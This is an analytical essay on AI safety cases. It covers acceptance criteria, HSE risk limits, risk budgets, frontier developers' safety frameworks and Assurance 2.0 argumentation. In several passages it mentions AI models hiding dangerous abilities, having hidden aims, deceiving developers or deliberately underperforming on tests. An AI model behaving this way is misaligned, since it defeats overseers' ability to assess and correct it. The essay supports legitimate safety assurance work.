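This argument doesn't assume that AI companies are dishonest or that their models are probably dangerous, but it does depend on how much harm delay causes, which people can easily underestimate. Rule B rejected 270 safe systems. If one of them would have helped doctors diagnose a deadly disease sooner, some patients would have died because it was rejected. Hardly anyone would know who they were, whereas the victims of an unsafe release would be on the news. A regulator who is blamed only for accidents will therefore tend to reject too many systems, while a developer, with the opposite incentives, will tend to reject too few.

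### Can a developer follow a good rule and still release an unsafe system?

Reviewers who follow Rule B will almost certainly approve an unsafe system over enough releases, even if nobody cheats or makes a careless mistake. Of the 640 systems they approve, 10 are unsafe, or 1 in 64.

Railton discusses a similar case. A person with the habit of helping immediately in emergencies will sometimes do the wrong thing when a moment's thought would have prevented it. The habit may still be the best one to have, because a quick response is better in most emergencies. Railton says that such a person had the best habit and did the wrong thing. He rejects the criterion, which some philosophers would use, that an act is right if it comes from the best habits a person could have.

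It makes sense to describe AI systems in the same way. The developer of the water-company model may have followed the best rule available, and its model was still unsafe. When Google writes that it will deem a risk acceptable, the wording is fine as a rule about what Google will do next, but it would be misleading if anyone took it to mean that the risk must be acceptable because Google followed its procedure. A company that made this mistake might be slow to withdraw a dangerous model because the model had passed.

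The developer may not deserve any blame for the release, but that depends partly on who chose the rule. If the developer picked Rule A to get quick approvals when the likely harm plainly called for Rule B, it is to blame for that choice, even if it then followed Rule A carefully.

### Can a lucky developer be at fault?

Mason imagines a driver approaching a familiar junction in the middle of the night, when there are rarely any other cars. Getting home sooner would let the driver send an email that might save a lot of people a lot of money. The driver speeds through without stopping. No car is coming, so nobody was going to get hurt, but most people would still think the driver did something wrong, because the driver couldn't have known the junction was clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same view of Jill. If she had prescribed drug B and it had cured John, people would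 still blame her for gambling with his life.

Philosophers who think the right act is whichever is in fact best have to describe these cases differently. They can say that the driver did the right thing but deserves blame for doing it recklessly. The difference hardly matters for deciding how to treat an AI developer, because on either description the developer is at fault if it releases a model without the checks that the possible harm called for.

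Luck of this kind would be very common. In the invented example, 90% of the systems are safe, so a developer that released its model without any review would release a safe one nine times out of ten. If regulators punished only developers whose models did harm, most reckless developers would go unpunished, and some would decide that the reviews had been unnecessary.

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on other shuttle flights, all of which returned safely. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, wrote that the damage was a warning that something was wrong. In a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote, he added that the lack of a catastrophe so far was "no guarantee that it will not the next time" unless people completely understood the problem. If an AI model behaves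 in ways that nobody expected but does no harm, its developer should treat that behavior as the same kind of warning.

### If people can only follow the rule, what use is the fact?

Defining a safe system as one that has passed the review runs into the problem that came up in the discussion of Manheim's post, because nobody could then say that an unsafe system had passed. Neither Rule A nor Rule B could let an unsafe system through under that definition, so Rule B would be no better than Rule A at keeping unsafe systems out.

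The fact also lets engineers treat accidents as evidence against the rule. Mason notes that people often ask what would really have been best because they want to learn from their mistakes. After treating John, Jill might discover that blood type determines which drug is the cure. She was right to prescribe drug A, but she can now do better for her next patient. If the right treatment had meant the one her rule recommended, she would have had nothing to learn.

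Suppose reviewers believe they are applying Rule B, but 3 of the first 20 systems they approve turn out to be unsafe. If their review were as strict as Rule B, the chance of finding 3 or more unsafe systems would be only about 0.4%. Under Rule A it would be about 14%. The reviewers should strongly suspect that their review is more lenient than they thought. One unsafe system in 20 would be much weaker evidence, because even under Rule B there is about a 27% chance of at least one.

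Developers have begun to plan for this kind of learning. Google says it tries to learn from incidents after release and uses them to improve its tools and policies. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers update a safety case after deployment, at regular intervals and when specific events occur. If a model met every condition and still did harm, the developer should revise the rule as well as the safety case, because repairing only that model would not stop another harmful one from passing the same review.

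Accidents are a terrible way to learn about catastrophes, though, and some unsafe models will never cause an accident. Developers can learn something beforehand from models they already know are dangerous. Kaur recommends running each test on a reference model that has the dangerous capability, to measure how often the test reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. A developer could also test the whole review by secretly adding several deliberately unsafe models and counting how many the reviewers approve.

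## How low must the risk be?

A company that plants unsafe models to test its reviewers must first decide how much risk makes a model unsafe. Engineers call this standard an acceptance criterion, meaning the level of risk, or the condition on risk, that counts as safe enough. Older industries mainly use three kinds of criterion, and each permits something the others would not.

### Ceilings, gross disproportion and comparisons

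The simplest criterion is a fixed ceiling on risk, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year for anyone living near a chemical plant. An operator that stays under the ceiling passes, even if it could halve the remaining risk by installing a £50 valve but doesn't.

British law would require that operator to buy the valve, because risks must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk in place only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

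Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs £3 million and would prevent one death on average, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would not require the safeguard. Under ALARP the operator should probably install it, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. The court did not say what multiple would count as gross, but Hansson's lifeboats, at more than $1 billion per life, would surely exceed it. An operator who trusted the calculation that the ship was practically unsinkable could therefore leave the lifeboats out. ALARP used alone also permits a very large risk if reducing it would cost enough.

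The third criterion is that a new system must be no worse than the existing one. French railway engineers call this "globalement au moins aussi bon" (overall at least as good), and people use similar reasoning when they compare self-driving cars with human drivers. This criterion doesn't require people to agree on a tolerable number of deaths, and it is fairly easy to check where there are good accident statistics. But it also allows a dangerous system to be replaced by an equally dangerous one.

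### The British figures

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines a ceiling with ALARP. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it gives these guidelines for a person's chance of dying from a hazard in any one year:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

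HSE expects the operator to reduce a risk above the upper figure or stop the activity, except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk between the two figures is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions if the risk is below the lower figure. The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public because someone else imposes the risk on them.

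HSE also regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This is the most useful of HSE's figures for comparison with AI, because California's law sets its threshold for a catastrophe at a similar number of casualties. The model with a 5% probability of a hidden aim had about a 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, which is about 125 times HSE's limit.

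### Why the figures fit catastrophic AI risk badly

HSE wrote its individual limits for hazards that kill a few people at a time. A technology that gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year might kill about 800,000 people a year, or it might have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Both risks are exactly at HSE's limit for the public, but most people would think the second much worse, since nobody would be left to recover from it. The 50-death figure takes some account of how many people die at once, but HSE meant it for major industrial accidents, not disasters that kill millions.

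Consent is another difficulty. A miner knows the job is dangerous, gets paid for it and can, at least in principle, leave. People who live near a chemical plant have less choice, but they may have a say in local planning and they can move away. Somebody who has never used a chatbot could die in a pandemic that an AI model helped to start, and could not avoid that risk by moving. If HSE is right to be stricter about risks that people have not chosen, the limit for this kind of risk should probably be stricter still, though HSE's figures do not show by how much.

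A regulator can compare a limit of 1 in 1,000 for miners with the number of miners who died last year, but frontier AI has no such record. Without one, two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how much a safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe, so ALARP can support almost any conclusion. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, and value each life at £2 million, as before. A safeguard that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is worth £200 million, and one that lowers it by 1 in a million is worth £2 million. If the safeguard costs £50 million, the developer has to adopt it in the first case but has a good argument for leaving it out in the second.

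### Dividing a total among many models

Frontier models can all endanger the same people, so a limit on each model's risk doesn't protect them unless someone also limits the total risk. This is less of a problem for chemical plants, because a second plant in another county mostly endangers different people.

Suppose a government decides that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period must not exceed 1%, and it expects 20 major releases in that time. (The 1% is only there to make the arithmetic easy. If a catastrophe meant human extinction, it would be an appallingly generous allowance.) With equal shares, each release gets

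1% / 20 = 0.05%

or 1 in 2,000. If developers instead treated 1% as the limit for every release, and the risks were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. And if four companies each kept carefully to a private budget of 1%, the public would face a total of nearly 4%.

With a fixed budget, accepting more risk now also leaves less for later models. If the first five models use 0.15% each, the other fifteen have to share 0.25%, which leaves about 0.017% each, or 1 in 6,000. Those later models will probably be more capable, and it will be harder to show that their risk is so low. A sensible regulator would save part of the budget for them. A company that expects others to use up the budget has a reason to release its models early.

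Adding up the shares is cautious, because the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances. It can be much smaller if, for instance, the models all have the same flaw. But each share has to cover everything the model might do, including during internal use before release and for as long as people use it, a period with no clear end if the model's weights are public.

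All of this requires numerical limits on risk. Some researchers have proposed one, such as Ryan Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%, but none of the three leading American developers includes a maximum probability of catastrophe in its acceptance test.

### What the companies' frameworks say

Most companies set capability thresholds instead, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A capability threshold describes an ability that would be dangerous without strong safeguards, not a level of risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a threshold for models that help non-experts develop known biological threats, and points out that harm also requires a person with hostile intentions and the resources to act on the model's advice. Two models with the same ability can therefore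 pose very different risks. After adding safeguards, a company needs a second test to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The table shows both tests, along with how each company treats its rivals' models and defines the harm it wants to prevent.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
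| Capability thresholds | Four, from help with known chemical or biological weapons to automated research | "High" and "Critical", plus separate tiers for regulators | "Critical" levels, and lower "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Test of remaining risk | A "strong argument", which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise unconditionally | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Remaining risk at an "acceptable level" |
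| Rivals' models | Can help to justify going ahead, and can trigger stricter commitments | Can lead OpenAI to adjust its requirements | Can count towards judging misuse risk acceptable |
| Harm in question | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage; for regulators, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Severe harm from scenarios involving weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research or misaligned models |

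OpenAI uses two very different definitions of severe harm. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the document it wrote for regulators but fall well short of the definition in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. One of its thresholds is more concrete and covers novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Two companies could therefore both report a "low" risk of catastrophe but be referring to disasters of very different sizes.

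Under the thresholds in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer suits the systems the company is building (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later OpenAI still applied the old thresholds when it announced, in *Path to Astra*, that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical, for cyberattacks. This triggered stronger safeguards, but readers could not tell from the category how likely a catastrophe was.

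Google introduced its tracked levels in April 2026 to catch "significant" risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. It also says safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation". This is looser than ALARP, which requires a company that leaves a risk in place to show that the money, time and effort needed to reduce it would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

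Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about the argument a developer should make. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy gives no number for "significantly". It also limits the increase in risk without specifying the starting level.

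Companies that describe risk in words may be more honest than companies that invent precise probabilities, but words are hard to add up. The headline claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include these three:

- Its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely".
- Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

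One reader might take these to mean a 20% chance of covert capabilities, a 5% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that mitigation fails. Multiplying those probabilities gives 0.4%, eight times the 0.05% share. Another reader might choose 10%, 1% and 30%, which gives 0.03%, within the share. (The multiplication is crude, since a model with covert capabilities might also be better at hiding its misalignment.) Both readings are reasonable, so a regulator with a risk budget couldn't tell from the words alone whether the models had exceeded their share.

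### Should rivals' models count?

All three companies allow for a version of the "no worse than the existing system" standard that compares a new model with what other developers have released. Google reasons that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI says it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the danger had really changed, saying so publicly, and judging that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

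Each company can be right that its own model adds little risk, while the models together put the public in great danger. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon. Each can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, because the terrorist would just use another company's. Yet if all five withdrew their models, the danger would largely disappear. French railways can compare new trains with old ones because the old trains have a known accident record and people have lived with that risk for years. A rival's AI model may be only a few months old, and nobody has ever accepted the risk from it.

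Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels", whatever its competitors did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic (2026) still listed the 2026 version as current on 2 December.

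The argument has some force, but it relies on two predictions, that rivals would continue if Anthropic paused and that having Anthropic at the frontier makes things safer. Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe both. A pause might persuade governments to act or make it easier for other companies to stop. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, concludes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

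The new policy has some protection against misuse of this argument. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If a comparison with rivals is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members.

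Comparisons with competitors can also make the policy stricter. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate its own research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will at least match their protections. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

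### Who may set the level?

Developers currently set the acceptable level of risk, largely because nobody else has. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the company's policy normally make the final decision. The House of Commons committee thinks that governments should decide which risks are acceptable, and the companies partly agree. Anthropic suggests in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. But someone still has to choose the level of risk that officials compare the results with.

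A government answers to voters, and it could make several companies share a risk budget, which no single company can do. But it has a weaker claim to accept risks for people who live elsewhere. If American officials accepted a 0.05% chance of a global pandemic from one release, they would be accepting it for several billion people who can't vote in American elections, many of whom might get little from the product.

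Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would rule out nearly everything, including cars and power stations. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) proposes a less demanding condition, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, we accept some danger from each other's cars, and in return we can all travel. Under this condition, an AI company would have to show that the people who may die in a catastrophe caused by its model also stand to gain from AI, which is harder to show for a subsistence farmer than for a shareholder.

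Habli and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, build a similar idea into the safety case. Their BIG argument (short for "balanced, integrated and grounded") connects the safety of an AI model to the safety of the wider system around it, and connects both to an ethics argument. The ethics argument covers safety alongside principles such as fairness, privacy and human autonomy. Where these conflict, the developer has to explain how the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, could understand and accept the trade-off. The ethics pattern it builds on also covers whether the benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on different groups.

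Suppose two versions of an AI system for diagnosing skin cancer would each save 100 lives and cause 10 deaths through mistakes. The first version's mistakes are spread evenly among patients, but nearly all of the second's affect patients with dark skin, because the training photographs included few such patients. Both versions have the same average risk and save the same number of lives, so a standard based on either measure would accept both or reject both. Under the BIG argument, the developer of the second version would have to justify the unequal distribution of harm, and probably couldn't.

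The BIG argument makes it harder for a company to hide a large risk behind large benefits, because it keeps the ethics argument separate from the arguments about the model and the system. Reviewers can then see how much risk the benefits are supposed to justify. Habli and colleagues leave it to the people affected and their representatives to decide how much risk is acceptable. For an AI system used in a hospital, those people are mostly patients and staff, and a regulator can consult them. But a frontier model could affect everyone alive, and no existing regulator represents them all.

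## What makes a safety argument sound?

A developer has to show that its system stays within the acceptable level of risk, and testing alone can't show that a risk is very low. Makers of commercial aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, note that if a system has run for a given number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for that long again without failing is only about 50%. Proving the required rate by testing would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Regulators certify aircraft anyway because they have other evidence that serious faults are absent, such as analysis of the design and software. Somebody has to combine this evidence into an argument, which can fail even if every fact in it is correct.

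Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking such arguments. The people making the argument first build a positive case for safety. They and others then look for reasons to doubt it, and finally someone decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The method is more demanding than normal practice. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who work on real cases, and at most two named it as a way they gain confidence. But Barrett and colleagues have tried it on the cyber inability template, inventing details where the template leaves gaps, so readers can see how it would work for AI.

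### Building the positive case

In a deductive step, true premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive step they only make it more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". If a group of subclaims only makes the claim above it more likely, either the reasoning is faulty or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a danger.

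Barrett and colleagues give an example from the part of the template about novel cyberattacks. They imagine a developer claiming that it would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its system offline. Three subclaims support this:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer revises its safety case within five days of detecting one.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

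The times for the three activities add up to seven (1 + 5 + 1), but the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a weekend could fall between one activity and the next. The developer therefore adds a side-claim that the three activities follow each other without delay. This makes the step deductive and gives a reviewer who suspects a delay a specific sentence to challenge.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The Ministry of Defence uses "valid" to mean something closer to what logicians call sound. Under Assurance 2.0, checking validity is almost mechanical. Software can confirm that every claim connects to a single top-level claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. It can't confirm that the premises are true, so people have to judge that.

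The lowest steps, from evidence to claims, can't be fully deductive. A successful shutdown drill does not guarantee that a company will shut its system down in a real emergency. The evidence has to pass a threshold of credibility, after which developers treat the claim as true in the rest of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say where that threshold should be. Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose it themselves, based on how dangerous the system is, so two developers could both follow the method and demand very different amounts of evidence.

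### Weighing the evidence

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the US Army Air Force should add armour to its planes' engines, although its records showed fewer bullet holes per square foot in the engines (1.11) than in the fuselage (1.73). The records covered only planes that had returned from combat. Planes could evidently get home with a damaged fuselage, while many of those hit in the engines had not come back.

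Bloomfield and Rushby use this story to explain why authors should write down what the evidence measures separately from what they want to conclude from it. In the cyber template, the measured claim is that the model scored below a threshold on certain exercises, and the useful claim is that the model would not help a non-expert attack a water company. An author who writes only the useful claim skips the inference from the first claim to the second, which is the step that most needs checking. The developer could also repeat the Air Force's mistake by relying on its monitoring records, which leave out attacks nobody noticed.

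Evidence also has to be less likely if the claim is false than if it is true, as the useless battery scans showed. Each further piece of evidence has to meet the same condition, given what people already know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first tests leave a 60% probability that a model is harmless. If the developer runs the same tests again, a harmless model has a 98% chance of passing, but a dangerous one that has already passed has a 93% chance, because whatever hid its abilities is probably still hiding them. Another pass would raise the probability that the model is harmless from 60% to only about 61%.

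The developer could instead hire experts to try to get dangerous help out of the model by any means. If they would get none from 90% of harmless models and 15% of dangerous ones that passed the first tests, then finding nothing raises the probability that the model is harmless from 60% to 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding evidence of a different kind from what the safety case already contains, because more of the same kind will rarely produce an unexpected result.

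Evidence can also support a combined claim without supporting each of its parts. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be red. Similarly, failing a test of finding vulnerabilities makes it more likely that a model can neither find nor exploit them, even if the test has nothing to do with exploiting them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want support for each part of a combined claim, which is a good reason for the template to have separate exercises for the two skills.

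### Searching for defeaters

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, a safety case might claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day. A rebutting defeater is that attackers work hard to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone noticed. Barrett and colleagues think this doubt would probably remain after investigation.

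An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. Suppose the developer cites its successful shutdown drill as evidence that it would take the system offline within a day. A real shutdown would cost the company a lot of money, and executives under that pressure might ignore the procedure. The drill didn't put them under that pressure, so it is poor evidence that they would follow the procedure in a real shutdown, even if they would in fact follow it.

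The two doubts call for different responses. The developer could answer the doubt about the drill with better evidence, perhaps a record of shutting down a profitable product on short notice. But better evidence that the monitoring software works as designed would not help with attacks outside what it monitors, so the developer would have to improve the monitoring or make a weaker claim. Some authors add a separate category, undermining defeaters, for doubts about the quality of the evidence, such as a suspicion that evaluators under commercial pressure chose tasks that made the model look harmless.

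Barrett and colleagues expect authors to be biased in favour of their own safety case. They compare the remedy to a trial, in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each argue one side. They suggest that the team first look for weaknesses itself, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not write the case would then challenge it, followed by outsiders. According to one person involved, external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

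Reviewers should look for errors of reasoning, among other flaws. "Uplift" might have a stricter meaning near the top of the case than in the supporting subclaims, or an evaluation might rest on the assumption that models lack the ability it is supposed to test. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a different team to write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

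The comparison with a trial has a weakness, because opposing biases cancel out only if both sides are about equally able to make their case. A prosecutor can call witnesses, but an outside reviewer with two weeks and a summary of the test results is in a much worse position than the company's own team.

### How one open doubt affects the whole case

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for how doubts spread. Every claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim becomes unsupported as soon as someone raises a doubt about it, even before anyone has investigated the doubt, and so does every claim that depends on it.

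If the doubt about the shutdown drill is unanswered, the claim that the developer would take the system offline within one day is unsupported. So are the claims that depend on it: the seven-day claim, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and the top-level claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Even perfect evidence about conventional attacks would not be enough to support the top-level claim, which needs both branches.

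A false subclaim normally makes the claim above it unsupported, not false. If monitoring took two days to detect an attack, the claim that detection takes one day would be false, but the developer might revise its safety case in four days and still meet the seven-day limit. But a developer that bears the burden of proof can't release its system whether the claim is false or only unsupported.

The developer can deal with a defeater in three ways. It can refute the defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken. If the doubt is correct, it can change the system or the argument. It can also accept the doubt as residual, which means that somebody has examined it, judged it too small to matter and recorded that decision. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping refuted defeaters in the case as notes, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see how it was answered.

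Accepting residual doubts is necessary because every real safety case has some, but it is also the easiest part of Assurance 2.0 to abuse. Once someone accepts a doubt, it no longer blocks the claims above it, so a company could complete any safety case by accepting every doubt it had failed to resolve. Bloomfield and Rushby want an explicit assessment of the risk before anyone accepts a doubt, but Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making that assessment.

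Barrett and colleagues also ran into a problem that may be common in AI. To accept the doubt that its monitoring might be too slow, a developer has to estimate how much harm a novel attack could do before anyone detected it. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee what a novel attack would be like, so there is very little to base the estimate on. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, which would mean arguing that people could withstand and recover from an attack nobody had predicted. That argument might work for a few hours of disruption at one company, but it would be much harder to make for the electricity grid.

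### Indefeasible justification

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, observes that knowing a system is safe would require omniscience. People can at best have a well-justified belief, and Rushby borrows a standard for it from the theory of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if people have considered and answered doubts about it thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Minor doubts can remain if people know about them and are confident they would not change the decision. Authors and reviewers can also use the standard to decide when to stop work.

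Being convinced that a system is safe is not enough to meet this standard. The Nimrod safety case convinced the people who wrote it, but no one had seriously looked for reasons to doubt its conclusion.

Being right is also different from being justified. A developer that releases an untested model may turn out to be right that it is safe, like the driver at the empty junction, but it has no justification for thinking so. A developer can also have a good justification and still be wrong. Suppose the developer in the water-company example had taken seriously the possibility that its testers might miss a way of prompting the model, and several independent teams had spent months looking for one and found nothing. The developer might then have had as good a justification as anyone could reasonably ask for, but the model would still have been unsafe.

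Much depends on which doubts count as credible, and honest reviewers can disagree about that. One may think a hidden aim is a serious possibility in any capable model, while another dismisses the idea until somebody finds one. The method requires them to argue the point openly, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

Probably no one could meet the standard for the most capable AI systems today. Bloomfield and Rushby, writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how its developers have dealt with them. Nobody understands a frontier model that well, so many claims about its behaviour are open to credible doubts that nobody can yet answer. An inability argument for a weak model is more likely to meet the standard, because if the model plainly can't do something,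 understanding why matters less.

A safety argument is either sound or not, but a decision-maker may want to know whether one sound case deserves more trust than another. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to quantify that trust.

### Counting resolved doubts

In 1620, Francis Bacon proposed that scientists establish a theory by refuting all the reasons why it might be false. In eliminative argumentation, safety case writers apply this idea by listing reasons to doubt each claim and trying to eliminate them one by one. Diemert and colleagues explain that the method's developers proposed expressing confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the total, such as 7 out of 10.

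A score of 7 out of 10 means that the authors have dealt with seven of the ten doubts they listed, not that the claim has a 70% probability of being true. Even 10 out of 10 would not make the claim certain, since the score covers only the doubts on their list. Still, unlike a general feeling of confidence, the count lets people see what work lies behind it and which doubts are still open.

Some safety engineers think that resolving a doubt about a safety argument only restores the confidence they had before it came up. Others think that finding and eliminating a possible flaw should add some confidence. The second view seems right when the investigation could have confirmed the doubt. If a team worries that a software tool was broken during testing, checks it properly and finds that it worked, the test results are more trustworthy than before. If the team just writes a paragraph explaining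 why the tool was probably fine, it has learned very little.

The main objection to counting resolved doubts is that some doubts matter far more than others. Suppose a developer has resolved 7 of 10 doubts about a model. The count is the same whether the other three concern the wording of a few test questions or one of them is that the model deliberately underperformed on every test. Diemert and colleagues note that the amount of confidence gained by resolving each doubt is undefined.

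Counting also creates bad incentives if people treat the result as a score. A developer that has resolved 7 out of 10 doubts could add ten trivial ones, resolve them and report 17 out of 20. A more careful team that found ten serious new problems would drop from 7 out of 10 to 7 out of 20, even though it understood its system better. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers record defeaters, or doubts about a safety argument, inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. The paper proposes a standard card for each defeater that states who raised the doubt and why, how severe and how likely the problem is, what the developer did about it and what risk remains.

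With that information, a reviewer could largely ignore the total and read the cards for the serious doubts. Assurance 2.0 is also stricter about the total. A case with 7 out of 10 doubts resolved gets no partial credit, and its top-level claim is unsupported until somebody resolves the other three or accepts them as residual doubts.

### Arguing for safety from design to retirement

All these checks could still come too late. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, of the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and keep working on it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a model that already exists. The argument is then essentially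 that the developer looked for problems and found none.

An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as those that show what happens when a bird hits a propeller, are only part of the argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues similarly want AI developers to explain the decisions they made during development. A developer might have to justify what it left in the training data, or its choice of a design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to follow.

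One sketch of a safety case covers two dangers, a model that deceives its developers about its aims and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer has to give evidence about the controls it used during development, at deployment and afterwards. In a simple example about weapons, there is too much training data for the developer to check and remove all the relevant information, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Since this works imperfectly, it also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

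The criticism matters because Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both supported safety cases for AI partly by pointing to their use in other industries. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries rely on, the industries' record gives little reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

This is a fair criticism of the cyber template, which starts from a finished model. It applies less well to OpenAI's recent guidelines, which require a training team to write its case before a run can continue. Feakins and colleagues' own sketch lists sensible controls at each stage but leaves out the hardest part, which is evidence of how well each control works. Without that evidence, a long record of careful decisions is just another conformance argument, because a developer could apply all the controls and still have a dangerous model.

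### When the system may be an adversary

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are hostile, thinks safety engineering is a poor guide to AI safety. Engineers understand an airliner's parts, but there are so many that the complexity is hard to manage. An AI system may be fairly simple apart from the model at its centre, which nobody understands well. The dangers AI companies most want to rule out also involve an adversary, either a human attacker or the model itself. Protecting a company against a disloyal employee may be a closer comparison than certifying an aircraft.

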